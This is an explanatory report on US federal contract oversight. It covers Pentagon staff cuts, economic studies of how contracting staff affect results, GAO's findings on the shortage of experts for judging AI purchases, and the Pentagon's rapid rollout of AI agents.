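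According to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, the Pentagon's growing use of AI could offset some of the staff losses, but contract administration will probably still be slower and oversight less predictable. *DCMA Adopts “Wartime” Strategic Plan to Accelerate Acquisition Oversight* (Smith, 2025) reports that DCMA's five-year strategy of December 2025 includes using AI to help monitor the defence industry.

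The Army is still changing the reorganisation. In July 2026 a spokeswoman told Breaking Defense that the service had adjusted its approach over the previous six months and would "keep what is working and change what is not".

### Fewer people to test weapons

The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the tests that show whether a weapon works under realistic conditions. Its staff are subject matter experts who check what the seller has built, but they do not manage contracts. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results. These are the office's authorised civilian posts.

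| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office regained some of its posts, but unevenly. Cyber assessment recovered almost all of its posts, while land warfare kept about a quarter of its original number.

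The office also oversees fewer weapons programmes, down from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO gives several reasons for the drop. Excluding the front office, there were about four programmes per post before the cuts and about five in January 2026. There would have been seven if the list had not shrunk.

It also does not reflect a loss of expertise. The office's action officers, who each follow particular weapons, told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. An expert on ships may be a poor judge of an armoured vehicle, even with enough time. The officers thought that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with unrecorded faults. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with such a fault. But they are also best placed to know what they no longer have time to check.

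The office also lost the help of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, which received a notice ending all its work for the office, CBS News reported. GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months. Hegseth's memorandum had projected savings of $300 million a year, according to Defense News. The salaries for 59 posts would be only a small part of that, so most of the savings presumably had to come from contracts like this one.

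The action officers also feared that the services might choose the "middle tier", a faster and increasingly common route for buying weapons, partly to avoid some of the tests. In June 2026 the office was analysing its staff and workload after questions from Congress.

Congress has also tightened the rules on cutting staff. The law already required the Pentagon to analyse how any budgeted reduction in civilian posts would affect seven things, including workload and readiness. But when GAO asked about 231 posts that DCMA had cut from its plans for fiscal year 2023, DCMA could document its analysis of only three. In the authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress extended the requirement to any cut of 50 or more civilians made outside the normal budget process. Most of the cuts in 2025 were made that way.

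GAO recommended that the department also collect lessons from the 2025 reductions before making any more. The department agreed, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in August 2026.

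## Whether more or better contract staff improves results

Economists studying peacetime government buying mostly find that busy offices write worse contracts and that competent offices have fewer delays and cost overruns. These findings make it more likely that the staff shortage caused some of the failures in Iraq and Afghanistan, but they do not show how many, because none of the studies measures what a contracting officer's representative (COR) does on site.

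The wartime inquiries also could not establish whether more or better contract staff improves results. Auditors found too few supervisors and bad work on the same contracts, but something else may have caused both. A base under fire, for example, is hard to staff and hard to build on. Simple comparisons can also make staff look less useful than they are, because an agency that buys difficult things may hire more staff and still have more delays.

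### Four explanations for the same failures

The Commission on Wartime Contracting estimated that waste and fraud had cost between $31 billion and $60 billion in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars. It attributed part of the loss to the fact that agencies "continue to lack sufficient staff and resources" to manage their contracts, as quoted in Warren and Huff's *Contracting Officer Workload and Contractual Terms* (2012). The Gansler Commission thought much the same. On this view, competent officials with enough time would have caught many of the faults, so the government should hire and train more of them.

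Between fiscal years 2000 and 2010, federal contract spending rose from just over $200 billion to more than $500 billion, while the number of contracting officers rose by 34 percent. This may mean that the government had too few officers, but critics of outsourcing can argue that it signed more contracts than any realistic staff could supervise. If so, hiring is a poor remedy, at least in a war. Contracting officer's representatives (CORs) come largely from the units that use the contracts, so supervising more contractors takes up the soldiers whom outsourcing was supposed to free.

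Others blame incentives, as Representative Duncan Hunter did when he attributed the bribery cases to dishonest officers. Honest people can have poor incentives too. A commander is accountable for his mission but seldom for the catering bill, and a contractor whose costs the government reimburses may gain little by saving money. Adding CORs will produce more reports, but it won't improve results if nobody has a reason to act on them.

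Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's case for faster buying suggests a fourth explanation, that rules and reviews hold back officials who would otherwise buy well. Some evidence for this comes from Chile, where *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) found that government offices used fewer auctions after an audit and gave more contracts to firms they already dealt with. Auditors had made more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct purchases and had found twice as many infractions, so an official who wanted a clean audit had good reason to avoid auctions, even though they were the more open procedure.

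More than one of these explanations may be true of the same contract. The statistical studies mostly test the first and the fourth.

### Busy contracting officers

Patrick Warren, an economist at Clemson University, studied how contracts change when the officers who write them have too much work. He expected busy officers to leave more out of their contracts, as happened with the kitchen in Afghanistan, so that the two sides would later have to renegotiate. An officer who foresaw this would have less reason to hold a full competition, because the work would change after the bidding, and less reason to fix the price.

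Warren used retirements to estimate how staffing affects contracts. Comparing well-staffed and badly staffed offices directly could mislead, because an office with harder contracts may employ more people. Federal employees tend to retire when they qualify for a full pension, so an office can lose several officers in one year for reasons unrelated to what it is buying. If its contracts get worse that year, the loss of staff is the likely cause. Economists call a chance event used in this way an instrumental variable.

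Warren (2014) reports in *Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms* that a higher workload reduced competition and the use of fixed prices, and increased costs and the risk of renegotiation. The data cover about 150,000 contracts from 85 civilian offices between 2000 and 2010. Warren accounted for each office's mix of purchases and the experience of its staff.

The 2012 report estimates that with 10 percent more officers, the share of contracts open to all bidders rose by about 4 percentage points, from roughly 40 percent. The probability that the agency would later terminate a contract fell by about 0.4 points, or roughly half, since fewer than 1 percent were terminated. For services contracts, the probability of a substantial later change fell by a little over 2 points, from 43 percent, but this estimate is only weakly distinguishable from chance.

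The effect on cost is much less certain. The central estimate is that 10 percent more officers would lower the final cost of a contract by about 3 percent, but the usual margin of error runs from a saving of about 9 percent to an increase of about 4 percent. Warren and Huff calculate that a typical agency could hire 44 more officers and save a net $15.5 million over 11 years. This calculation relies on the uncertain cost estimate and combines the staff of a typical large office with the contracts of an average one, so it is only an illustration.

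Retirement is also an imperfect test of workload because the people who leave are usually experienced. Warren controlled for the share of long-serving officers, but that share would not reflect the loss of one person who knew every local supplier. Offices with more experienced staff had better results in much the same way as offices with more staff.

The study is also better evidence about writing contracts than about supervising them. *Workload and R&D procurement* (2022) notes that at larger agencies other staff often take the lead once the contract is signed.

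### Competent offices

In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020) studied the quality of federal offices rather than the number of their staff. They recorded delays, cost overruns and renegotiations for 122,533 completed service and construction contracts that 96 federal bureaus awarded between 2010 and 2015.

Their measure of competence is crude. It comes from an annual survey in which federal employees rate the overall quality of their own unit's work. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest ratings, but their contracts ran later and further over budget than those of the Departments of Justice and Veterans Affairs, which had the lowest. This is probably because what NASA buys is harder to deliver.

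To get round this, Decarolis and colleagues used the deaths of relatively young, well-paid managers and office staff. Such deaths disrupt a bureau unexpectedly and should be unrelated to how difficult its contracts are. They estimated that a bureau one standard deviation more competent (a typical difference between bureaus) had 23 percent fewer days of delay, 29 percent lower cost overruns and about half as many renegotiations.

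If every bureau had matched NASA's John Glenn Research Center, which was in about the top tenth, overruns would have been $14.7 billion lower, a third of the sample's total. In an earlier version, *Bureaucratic competence and procurement outcomes*, Decarolis and Iossa (2018) put the saving at $13.5 billion. The two versions differ more on delays, which would have fallen by 7.2 million days in the first and 4.8 million in the second.

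These effects are about ten times as large as those from a simple comparison and should be read with some caution. The method attributes the whole effect of a manager's death to the change in the bureau's competence. If a contract is delayed because the manager's position was vacant for six months, the estimate overstates the effect of competence. The survey also covers everyone in a bureau, which on average has about 4,000 managers and office staff, most of whom never work on contracts.

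The study also examined what makes a bureau competent. The survey has separate questions on skills, incentives and cooperation. Cooperation seemed to matter most, though the evidence from deaths cannot cleanly separate the three. This is plausible for contractor supervision, where the person who sees a fault is usually not the one who can act on it. The finding also suggests that certifying each contracting officer is not enough.

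### Individual buyers in Russia

The clearest evidence that individual officials matter comes from simpler purchases. In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023) studied 16 million Russian public purchases of off-the-shelf goods. They used the contract texts to group purchases of nearly identical items, then examined why some buyers paid more than others for the same thing.

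In Russia, a school or hospital buys through a procurement officer, who runs an online auction for it. Many organisations use several officers, and many officers serve several organisations. If one hospital pays lower prices after switching to a new officer, and another pays higher prices after losing her, the officer is probably responsible. With thousands of such switches, Best and colleagues could separate the officer's effect on prices from the organisation's.

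The officers and organisations together accounted for 39 percent of the variation in prices, in about equal parts. Best and colleagues' 2018 draft had put the figure at 60 percent, so the share depends a good deal on the method. According to the published version, raising the worst quarter of buyers to the level of a buyer at the 75th percentile would cut spending by about 12 percent, or $10 billion a year. The buyers who paid less also tended to have fewer problems such as delays and cost overruns.

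Better buyers set lower maximum prices and attracted more bidders. Measures of corruption did not help predict which buyers were better. This is some evidence that dishonesty does not explain all the differences between buyers, at least for this kind of purchase. But the study does not show how to improve bad buyers.

Evidence from Russia shows that the same rule can suit one buyer and not another. To favour domestic manufacturers, Russia paid winning bidders who offered foreign products only 85 percent of their bid, for some goods at certain times of year. The rule lowered prices by 12 percent when the least effective quarter of officials applied it, because it drew in local firms that would not otherwise have bid. The most effective quarter saved 0.7 percent, and some of the best buyers paid more under the rule. Rules can therefore get in the way of good buyers, but removing one may be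 costly if most buyers are not good.

### When more checking makes things worse

*Oversight and Efficiency in Public Projects* (Calvo, Cui and Serpa, 2018), a study of 262,857 American public infrastructure projects, reached the result least favorable to closer supervision. Under a federal rule, procurement officers actively oversee the contractor's operations if the project's budget is above a cutoff, and waive most checks if it is below.

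This allows a fairly clean comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. Suppose the cutoff were $100,000. A project with a budget of $101,000 should be much like one with $99,000, except that officials check the first more closely. If delays jump at the cutoff, the closer checks are the most likely reason.

*Oversight and Efficiency in Public Projects* estimates that oversight increased delays by 6.1 to 13.8 percent and cost overruns by 1.4 to 1.6 percent. Oversight did the most harm when the contractor was new to public projects, when the work needed a lot of labour, or when the contract already rewarded good performance. With experienced contractors, it did less harm and sometimes helped. Serpa told Haynes, in an article for McGill University, that the paperwork is redundant if a firm already has another incentive to do the job well.

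The finding about new contractors is hard to reconcile with the advice from Iraq and Afghanistan, where officials thought local firms needed more supervision because they lacked experience. Both may be right, since an inexperienced builder could struggle with American paperwork and still benefit from an engineer checking the foundations.

The design measures the effect of oversight only on projects near the cutoff, so the results may not apply to the State Department's $786 million order for police training, which was far from any such cutoff. Officials who dislike the checks may also trim a budget to get under the cutoff, and then the projects on either side are no longer comparable. A bigger problem is that good oversight can worsen the outcomes being measured. A COR who finds a cracked weld and makes the builder replace the staircase delays the project and may raise its cost, even though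 the new staircase is safer for the soldiers who use it.

Gori, Lattarulo and Mariani (2021) studied an Italian regional law under which the regional government monitors important public works managed by local authorities, and found that those works finished sooner. The region was monitoring the local authorities as buyers, and they may have caused the delays.

### Whether the findings conflict

Warren found that more staff improved contracts, while Calvo and his co-authors found that more supervision slowed projects down. These American studies measure different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

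| Study | What differed between the contracts | What the study recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and Huff | How many contracting officers the office had for its workload | Competition, pricing, later changes, cost |
| Decarolis and colleagues | How well the whole bureau worked | Delays, overruns, renegotiations |
| Best and colleagues | Which official and organisation made the purchase | Mainly the price of identical goods |
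| Calvo and colleagues | Whether officials had to check the contractor's operations | Delays and overruns |

Hiring another officer gives each officer more time per contract. If a rule adds compulsory checks but nobody adds staff, officers have less time for their other contracts, and Warren's results suggest that those contracts will suffer. This may explain some of the delay that Calvo and his co-authors found, although that is a guess.

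The oversight study also does not measure what inspectors know. In the example of the caterer who skips the nightly clean, it would measure how often somebody visits the kitchen, but not whether the visitor would recognise that it was dirty. The competence study comes closer to measuring this knowledge, but it rates whole bureaus, and a bureau with a good rating may still have no electrician.

The evidence moderately supports the first explanation, because both the number and the quality of staff seem to matter, at least for writing contracts and keeping them on time. The evidence from Chile and from the projects near the cutoff also gives some support to the fourth. Both explanations could be true, since a government can have too few good buyers and also waste the time of those it has.

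These studies don't test the explanation that blames outsourcing, because none compares contracted work with the same work done by government staff. They also offer little evidence on incentives. Decarolis and his co-authors found no clear harm from incentives within American bureaus. They contrast this with research by Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger in Nigeria, where officials with more autonomy completed more projects and those under stronger incentives and monitoring completed fewer. Neither result concerns commanders who are reluctant to spare soldiers to monitor contractors.

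### From peacetime purchases to a war zone

Warren and Huff also examined 4.6 million defence contracts from 2005 to 2010, including those in Iraq and Afghanistan. They could not use retirements this time because defence contracting offices are about three times as large as civilian ones, so retirements average out and seldom leave an office suddenly short of staff. The defence results are therefore associations, and some other change in an office could explain them.

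Outside the war zones, defence offices with more officers held more open competitions. They made fewer later changes to most kinds of contract, but more to simple purchase orders. They also used fixed prices less, contrary to Warren's theory and the civilian results.

For contracts in Iraq and Afghanistan, most of these links were similar or slightly weaker. The study concludes that hiring would help domestic purchases at least as much as wartime ones. That may be right for the terms of a contract, but the study counts the officers in the office that awarded it, not the CORs at the base.

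Wartime spending was also unusually concentrated. About 600 very large orders, mostly under LOGCAP and similar contracts, made up some 70 percent of unclassified spending in the two countries the study covered. The rest went on about 45,000 small fixed-price contracts. The study found no sign that more contracting officers made the large orders cheaper. If anything, the orders tended to cost more when there were more officers, though the relationship was barely distinguishable from chance. The price of such an order probably depends more on how many soldiers the Army wants to feed than on how many contracting officers it has.

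Several of the measures are less reliable in a war. A renegotiated contract is often a sign of bad planning in peacetime, but an officer in Afghanistan may have been right to change a contract promptly because the unit had moved or the enemy had closed the road. Competition helps less where only one firm will drive to the base. The Russian method needs thousands of purchases of the same item, and in a war zone even similar jobs, such as building guard towers, differ somewhat from site to site.

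None of the four studies measured safety. By the measures that Decarolis and Calvo used, the contract to maintain Staff Sergeant Ryan Maseth's building would have counted as a success if it had run on time and within budget, with no renegotiation, even though the water pump was ungrounded.

The size of the shortage in Afghanistan also makes Warren's figures hard to apply there. They describe what happens when an office has 10 percent more or fewer officers than usual, but the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) at one point lacked more than half of the CORs it said it needed in Afghanistan. The damage might grow faster than the shortage, as contracts go entirely unwatched, or more slowly, if the agency covers the most dangerous services first, as it tried to do.

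A better test for the war zones would use the rotation of units, which left some contracts without a COR for reasons unrelated to the contractor. Researchers could compare the contractors' work during those gaps with their work before and after. But they would need another source for faults during the gaps, because no COR was there to record them.

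## How agencies buy AI, and who there can judge it, 2023 to 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials at all five federal agencies questioned had difficulty buying AI because they had too little access to subject matter experts such as data scientists and software engineers. The agencies are still buying AI, mostly as a service that the vendor runs and keeps changing. The White House budget office has told agencies to test what they buy, and the Pentagon has opened an AI platform to some three million people, but neither has specified how many experts are needed to judge these systems.

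### Thirteen purchases at four agencies

The auditors examined 13 purchases in depth: four each at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and two at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government. They read 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials who worked on them. The fifth agency was the Department of Commerce, whose standards institute develops ways to test AI.

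The auditors picked the purchases for variety, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how common any problem is across the government, which more than doubled its use of AI between 2023 and 2024. The Pentagon does not have to publish a list of its AI uses. For its four purchases, the auditors worked from a classified list of more than 200 activities.

One of the 13 systems compares travellers' faces at airports. Another searches imagery for possible targets, which people then assess, and a third helps assess veterans' benefits claims. GAO did not describe any of them as an AI agent, so the study is evidence about buyers of AI in general. At least three of the 13 were out of use by February 2026.

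The auditors grouped the officials' complaints into six areas.

| Difficulty | An example |
|---|---|
| Access to subject matter experts | Veterans Affairs struggled to write criteria for choosing a vendor |
| Rights to data and intellectual property | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share a system's damage assessments with state partners because it had not obtained the rights |
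| Slow purchasing procedures | Leaders at Veterans Affairs said an ordinary contract could take two years to award |
| Defining requirements and contract terms | The Pentagon's Maven programme could not hold vendors to weekly deliveries that its early contracts had not clearly required |
| Testing before and after the award | Officials at the standards institute said that no well-defined, universal tests for AI exist yet |
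| Prices and total cost | A proposal to the Army put the licence for a targeting aid at about $300,000 per vehicle per year |

The five agencies agreed partly because of GAO's method. The auditors kept the difficulties that most of the agencies had raised, then checked that each was an issue at all five. An official who hears that other agencies lack experts is unlikely to say that his own has enough. GAO also did not count the experts or vacant posts at each agency.

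Sources outside the agencies offer some support. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, lists a lack of technically expert staff as a barrier to agencies' use of AI, a finding from both its panel of 11 specialists from universities and industry and its literature review. The individual purchases are better evidence than these opinions because they show what officials could not do.

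### What officials could not judge or demand

Veterans Affairs needed technical expertise before it had a vendor. When an agency invites proposals, it publishes the factors on which it will compare them. Officials buying the system for benefits claims told GAO that they struggled to set useful factors because they had too little technical expertise. If one company said its system was 95 percent accurate and another said 92, a data scientist would ask which benefits claims each had tested, and whether they included old or badly scanned records. An agency that doesn't ask may choose the company with the easier test.

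The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, had the same trouble after awarding a contract. It uses AI to spot unusual activity on computer networks, and relies on experts to check that the vendor's product detects threats efficiently. Officials had difficulty getting data scientists and cybersecurity experts, and reported delays in their work on the purchase, but no missed attacks. The shortage is probably at least as bad at agencies that know less about computers than this one, which specializes in cybersecurity.

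FEMA wanted generative AI, which produces text or images, to help draft plans that prepare communities for disasters. A new contract would have taken too long to meet its deadlines, so the agency placed an order under an existing GSA arrangement with approved vendors. This limited the terms it could add, and officials said they could not require the vendor to do any testing after the award that might improve the planning features. Even if a data scientist on the staff had seen that the plans were poor, the contract gave the agency no right to demand the tests. The officials in Afghanistan who forgot to order a kitchen were in much the same position, except that FEMA knew what it was giving up.

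Sometimes agencies get AI they did not ask for. GSA bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the vendor added a customer support chatbot that GSA had not required. The chatbot may be useful, and GAO notes that agencies can get improvements sooner when vendors offer them. But if the contract does not mention the chatbot's accuracy, officials have no agreed standard for judging an answer wrong, and they may face unplanned costs.

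The Pentagon got better at buying Maven, which searches imagery for possible targets. It first paid for Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials later added performance measures to follow-on contracts, and tried out several vendors on small contracts before committing to larger ones. They also assembled teams of computer scientists, software engineers, testers and cybersecurity experts. Few agencies are likely to have so many specialists.

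Some judgements about AI don't need a specialist. The Army rejected the $300,000 licence because it would have cost more than $500 million a year across the fleet, on top of the vehicles themselves. Officials needed only arithmetic to see the problem, once they knew how many vehicles the licence would cover and for how long. But the Army's own AI staff warned that buyers often overlook other costs, such as the computing power a system needs after training.

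### A service that changes after the buyer accepts it

Most of the contracts in the study were for services. The agency typically pays for access to software that the vendor hosts, maintains and updates. This suits a fast-moving market because the agency avoids owning a model that is out of date in a year. A senior GSA official compared choosing an AI company now to choosing a search engine in the early 2000s, when a buyer might have committed to AltaVista just before Google overtook it. Officials who managed some of the most advanced systems told GAO that the quality of a vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms.

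A service is also hard to supervise for the same reason dining halls were, because a good inspection in March is weak evidence that the service will be good in April. With AI, this is true for two separate reasons.

The first is model drift, a decline in reliability over time that can happen even when the software stays the same, because the cases it handles have changed. FEMA officials expected this with a system that assessed storm damage from aerial images. It had trouble telling one type of dwelling from another, and they thought it would be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. It could therefore perform well after one hurricane and badly after the next.

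The other reason is that the vendor replaces the model. The new version is usually better on average, but it may be worse at the job the agency bought the model for, and it may cost much more. GSA runs a set of tests on leading models, partly to find out whether new versions justify their prices.

Detecting a change takes some statistical knowledge. Imagine a system that reads benefits claims and gets 95 percent of them right, then drops to 90 percent after an update. An official who checks 20 claims should expect one mistake from the old version and two from the new, but either version could easily produce either number by chance. If she checks 500 claims, she should expect about 25 mistakes from the old version and 50 from the new, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who knows benefits law still has to work out the right answer to all 500.

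### Agreements outside the ordinary rules

The Pentagon buys some of its AI through other transaction agreements, which are largely exempt from federal procurement rules. Congress lets the Pentagon use them for research, prototypes and the production that follows. They attract companies that rarely sell to the government and are wary of its intellectual property terms, its slow awards and the special accounting systems it can require.

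In return, the Pentagon loses protections that an ordinary contract contains by default, such as clauses that help officials see a contractor's costs. GAO had found in earlier work that other transaction agreements carry a risk of less accountability and transparency. Officials must decide which protections to write into each agreement, so the government's protection depends on how much its negotiators know. These agreements therefore suit expert buyers better than inexperienced ones.

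In July 2025 the Pentagon signed such agreements with four leading AI companies. It may spend up to $200 million on each, or $800 million in total. The auditors examined these agreements in less depth than the contracts in their sample, all of which were earlier.

### What the budget office requires

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) set out what agencies must do when they buy AI. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, and officials usually call the memorandum M-25-22. It replaced OMB's *M-24-18* (2024), which had also stressed cooperation between officials from different fields.

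| Stage | Agencies must | Agencies should, or should consider |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Identify the likely uses of the system and, where practicable, whether any is "high-impact" | Assemble a team with expertise in purchasing, technology, law, privacy and other fields |
| Choosing a vendor | Test the proposed systems as far as practicable | Ask for demonstrations in realistic conditions |
| Writing the contract | Secure the right to monitor and evaluate the system regularly | Make the vendor meet a performance standard before it releases a new version, or go back to the old one; require notice of new features |
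| After signing | Oversee the system in line with the contract | Compare its value with its cost; decide in advance when to stop using it |

A use is high-impact if the system's output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, a person's rights, safety or access to benefits.

The memorandum sets good rules for testing. An agency that runs its own evaluation must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble real cases and be inaccessible to the vendor, because a vendor that has seen the test cases can tune its system to them. The agency may instead let the vendor do the testing, but it must then watch closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to verify.

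It is weaker on updates, because its provisions about new versions and features are only recommendations. An agency could comply by signing a contract that lets it test the system every quarter but does not require the vendor to announce a new model introduced the day after a test. The official who checked 500 claims in March would not know to check them again.

The memorandum also assumes that the experts exist. It tells agencies to draw on colleagues with the relevant knowledge, but officials at Veterans Affairs could not have solved their problem that way. It warns that government staff may need to monitor performance more actively, yet it provides no posts or money.

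Vought's rules exempt the intelligence agencies, AI that is part of a national security system, and common commercial products with some AI in them, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. The national security exemption would cover a targeting aid but probably not a tool for filling in travel forms. The rules also do not cover AI that a contractor chooses to use in its own work, though agencies must consider whether to make contractors disclose it.

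The rules apply to purchases that agencies first advertised on or after 30 September 2025, and to contracts they extended after that date. All 44 agreements the auditors read were older, so their report describes the problems the memorandum was meant to solve but cannot show whether it is working.

When the White House (2025) announced the new policies, however, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer attributed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely to "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". FEMA's experience supports him. It accepted a contract that had no terms for testing because the ordinary process was too slow. But even with a faster process, Veterans Affairs would not have known which vendor to choose.

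### Lessons that nobody wrote down

Agencies with few experts can still learn from one another. M-25-22 ordered GSA to build an online repository where agencies could share contract clauses, negotiated prices and other useful material. The Gansler Commission had made a similar request for wartime buyers, asking for sample contracts and statements of work.

GAO found that the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA itself were not ready to contribute, because none of them systematically collected lessons from their AI purchases, and their policies did not require them to. Officials at all the agencies said they had been left to work out on their own how to buy AI.

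Veterans Affairs tried a system that read veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, but gave it up in January 2023 after deciding that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. The decision was sensible, but officials did not document their findings for other buyers, although the department had several other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide. FEMA told its vendor that the damage-assessment system confused different dwellings, but kept no record of this for colleagues who might use the same contract after another disaster.

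In June 2022 the Pentagon told its AI office to develop a set of purchasing tools, with standard wording for testing, monitoring and data rights. The tools were reportedly still under development in September 2025.

GAO reviewed the agencies' policies as of that September, three months before they had to comply with M-25-22, so some agencies may still have been revising theirs. GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require its officials to collect lessons and submit them to the repository. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to finish by July 2026. GAO lists the recommendations as open until it can confirm what the agencies have done.

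The recommendation is inexpensive and worth carrying out, but it would help only modestly with the first of the six difficulties, because a library of good clauses is most useful to someone who can tell which clause fits. The auditors made no recommendation about how many experts agencies should employ.

### The Pentagon's order to move faster

The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and launched seven pace-setting projects. One is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another is to work out how to build and deploy agents for office work quickly and securely.

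Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. His strategy requires officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and contracting, and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". New contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so vendors cannot restrict lawful military uses of their models.

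Parts of the strategy would strengthen the Pentagon as a buyer. It calls for competition between small teams and feedback from users within days. It also requires designs that let another company connect to a system without the original vendor's help, which makes a bad product easier to replace. But the department will decide which projects to keep funding mainly by how much people use them and how they affect the mission. A popular tool that is often wrong would score well on use, so identifying it as a bad product would depend largely on how carefully officials measure its effect on the mission.

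Courtney (2026) reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the military services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks, far more than the 30-day target. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the new board will close the gap, because the board deals with obstacles one at a time after they arise.

He also notes that experts may be doing some work twice. If the Air Force has approved a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wants to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers do not have to accept or even read the Air Force's results. A joint standard for test evidence would save these scarce experts some time. The Pentagon is also trying out AI agents on parts of the authorisation paperwork, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). This may speed up the drafting, but an official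 still has to judge whether the documents are accurate.

Congress has put more emphasis on checking AI models. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 ordered the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to assess the models and develop standards for their performance and testing. It also required a policy on AI security that covers staff training. Courtney observes that the same workforce has to carry out both the act and Hegseth's strategy, and that neither explains how the services should do so.

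### AI agents in use at the Pentagon

Most of the Pentagon's agents run on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. It began with Google's Gemini in December 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model followed in August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had also planned to offer Anthropic's Claude, but Anthropic wanted the contract to bar its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge ruled the designation illegal.

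Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that by July 2026 GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents. In September it had more than two million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Defense One page that Google sponsored, gives a vendor's claim of over half a million agents, with 40,000 in the first week. The number of agents is weak evidence of how much work they do. Williams, in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents*, reports an average of 25,000 sessions a day when there were over 100,000 agents. Each agent therefore ran about once every four days on average, and many were probably idle.

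These agents handle routine office tasks on unclassified networks. In effect, the Pentagon buys the platform, and its employees build the agents with tools that need little programming. No contracting officer writes requirements for each agent or appoints a contracting officer's representative (COR) to oversee it. Someone who builds an agent to process travel claims presumably understands the task, an advantage many CORs in Afghanistan lacked, but may know much less about how language models fail.

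Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, is more cautious with agents that do more consequential work. In April 2026 it set up a task force to develop agents for jobs such as analysing data and finding weaknesses in networks. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that people checked all of the agents' work and retrained the agents when necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The command gives each agent more freedom as it proves reliable.

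Eubank also said that none of the agents had yet strayed. He is hardly a neutral judge, but unlike most agencies, his command has specialists who do the same work as the agents and should recognise a bad result. It is less certain how long they can keep checking everything, because the Army wants agents that respond to an attack faster than a person can.

The Army started a purchase of AI agents called Project Griffin. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, it invited proposals in late August 2026, left the competition open for one week and received 108. It cut the field to ten companies and then to two, and expected to make the awards on 16 October. That is about six weeks after the competition closed, compared with the two years that Veterans Affairs described. The speed is impressive, but reviewers had to compare many technical claims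 in that time, and the Army had not yet decided which actions it would let the agents take.

### Training, hiring and central buying

Agencies can get more expertise in several ways, most of which officials have described without saying how many people are involved. Hegseth's strategy directed the whole department to use special hiring and pay powers for AI specialists, and required each part of the department to submit, by 10 March 2026, a plan for hiring and developing them. The strategy set deadlines for writing and approving the plans but no target for the number of specialists. It came just after a year in which the Pentagon cut its civilian workforce by about a tenth.

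The department's AI office has recruited from industry. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* describes a team drawn partly from the private sector, which Hegseth hoped would attract other technologists. People who have built AI products should be good at questioning a vendor's claims, but the team's first job was to define measures of how fast the department deployed AI, rather than to test whether the AI worked.

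Another Pentagon team sends specialists to the units that will use the agents. This pairs someone who knows the work with someone who knows the technology, as a good purchase would. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the team, said in November 2026 that an agent it had built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. A second agent cut the time for a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. These figures measure time, but a faster report is an improvement only if it is about as accurate as the old one.

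Training for buyers is more modest. GSA holds monthly meetings for officials across the government on federal guidance and available AI products. The agency that runs Maven brought its lawyers, programme staff and contracting staff together for two days to discuss data rights, and afterwards they told GAO they needed more training on the subject.

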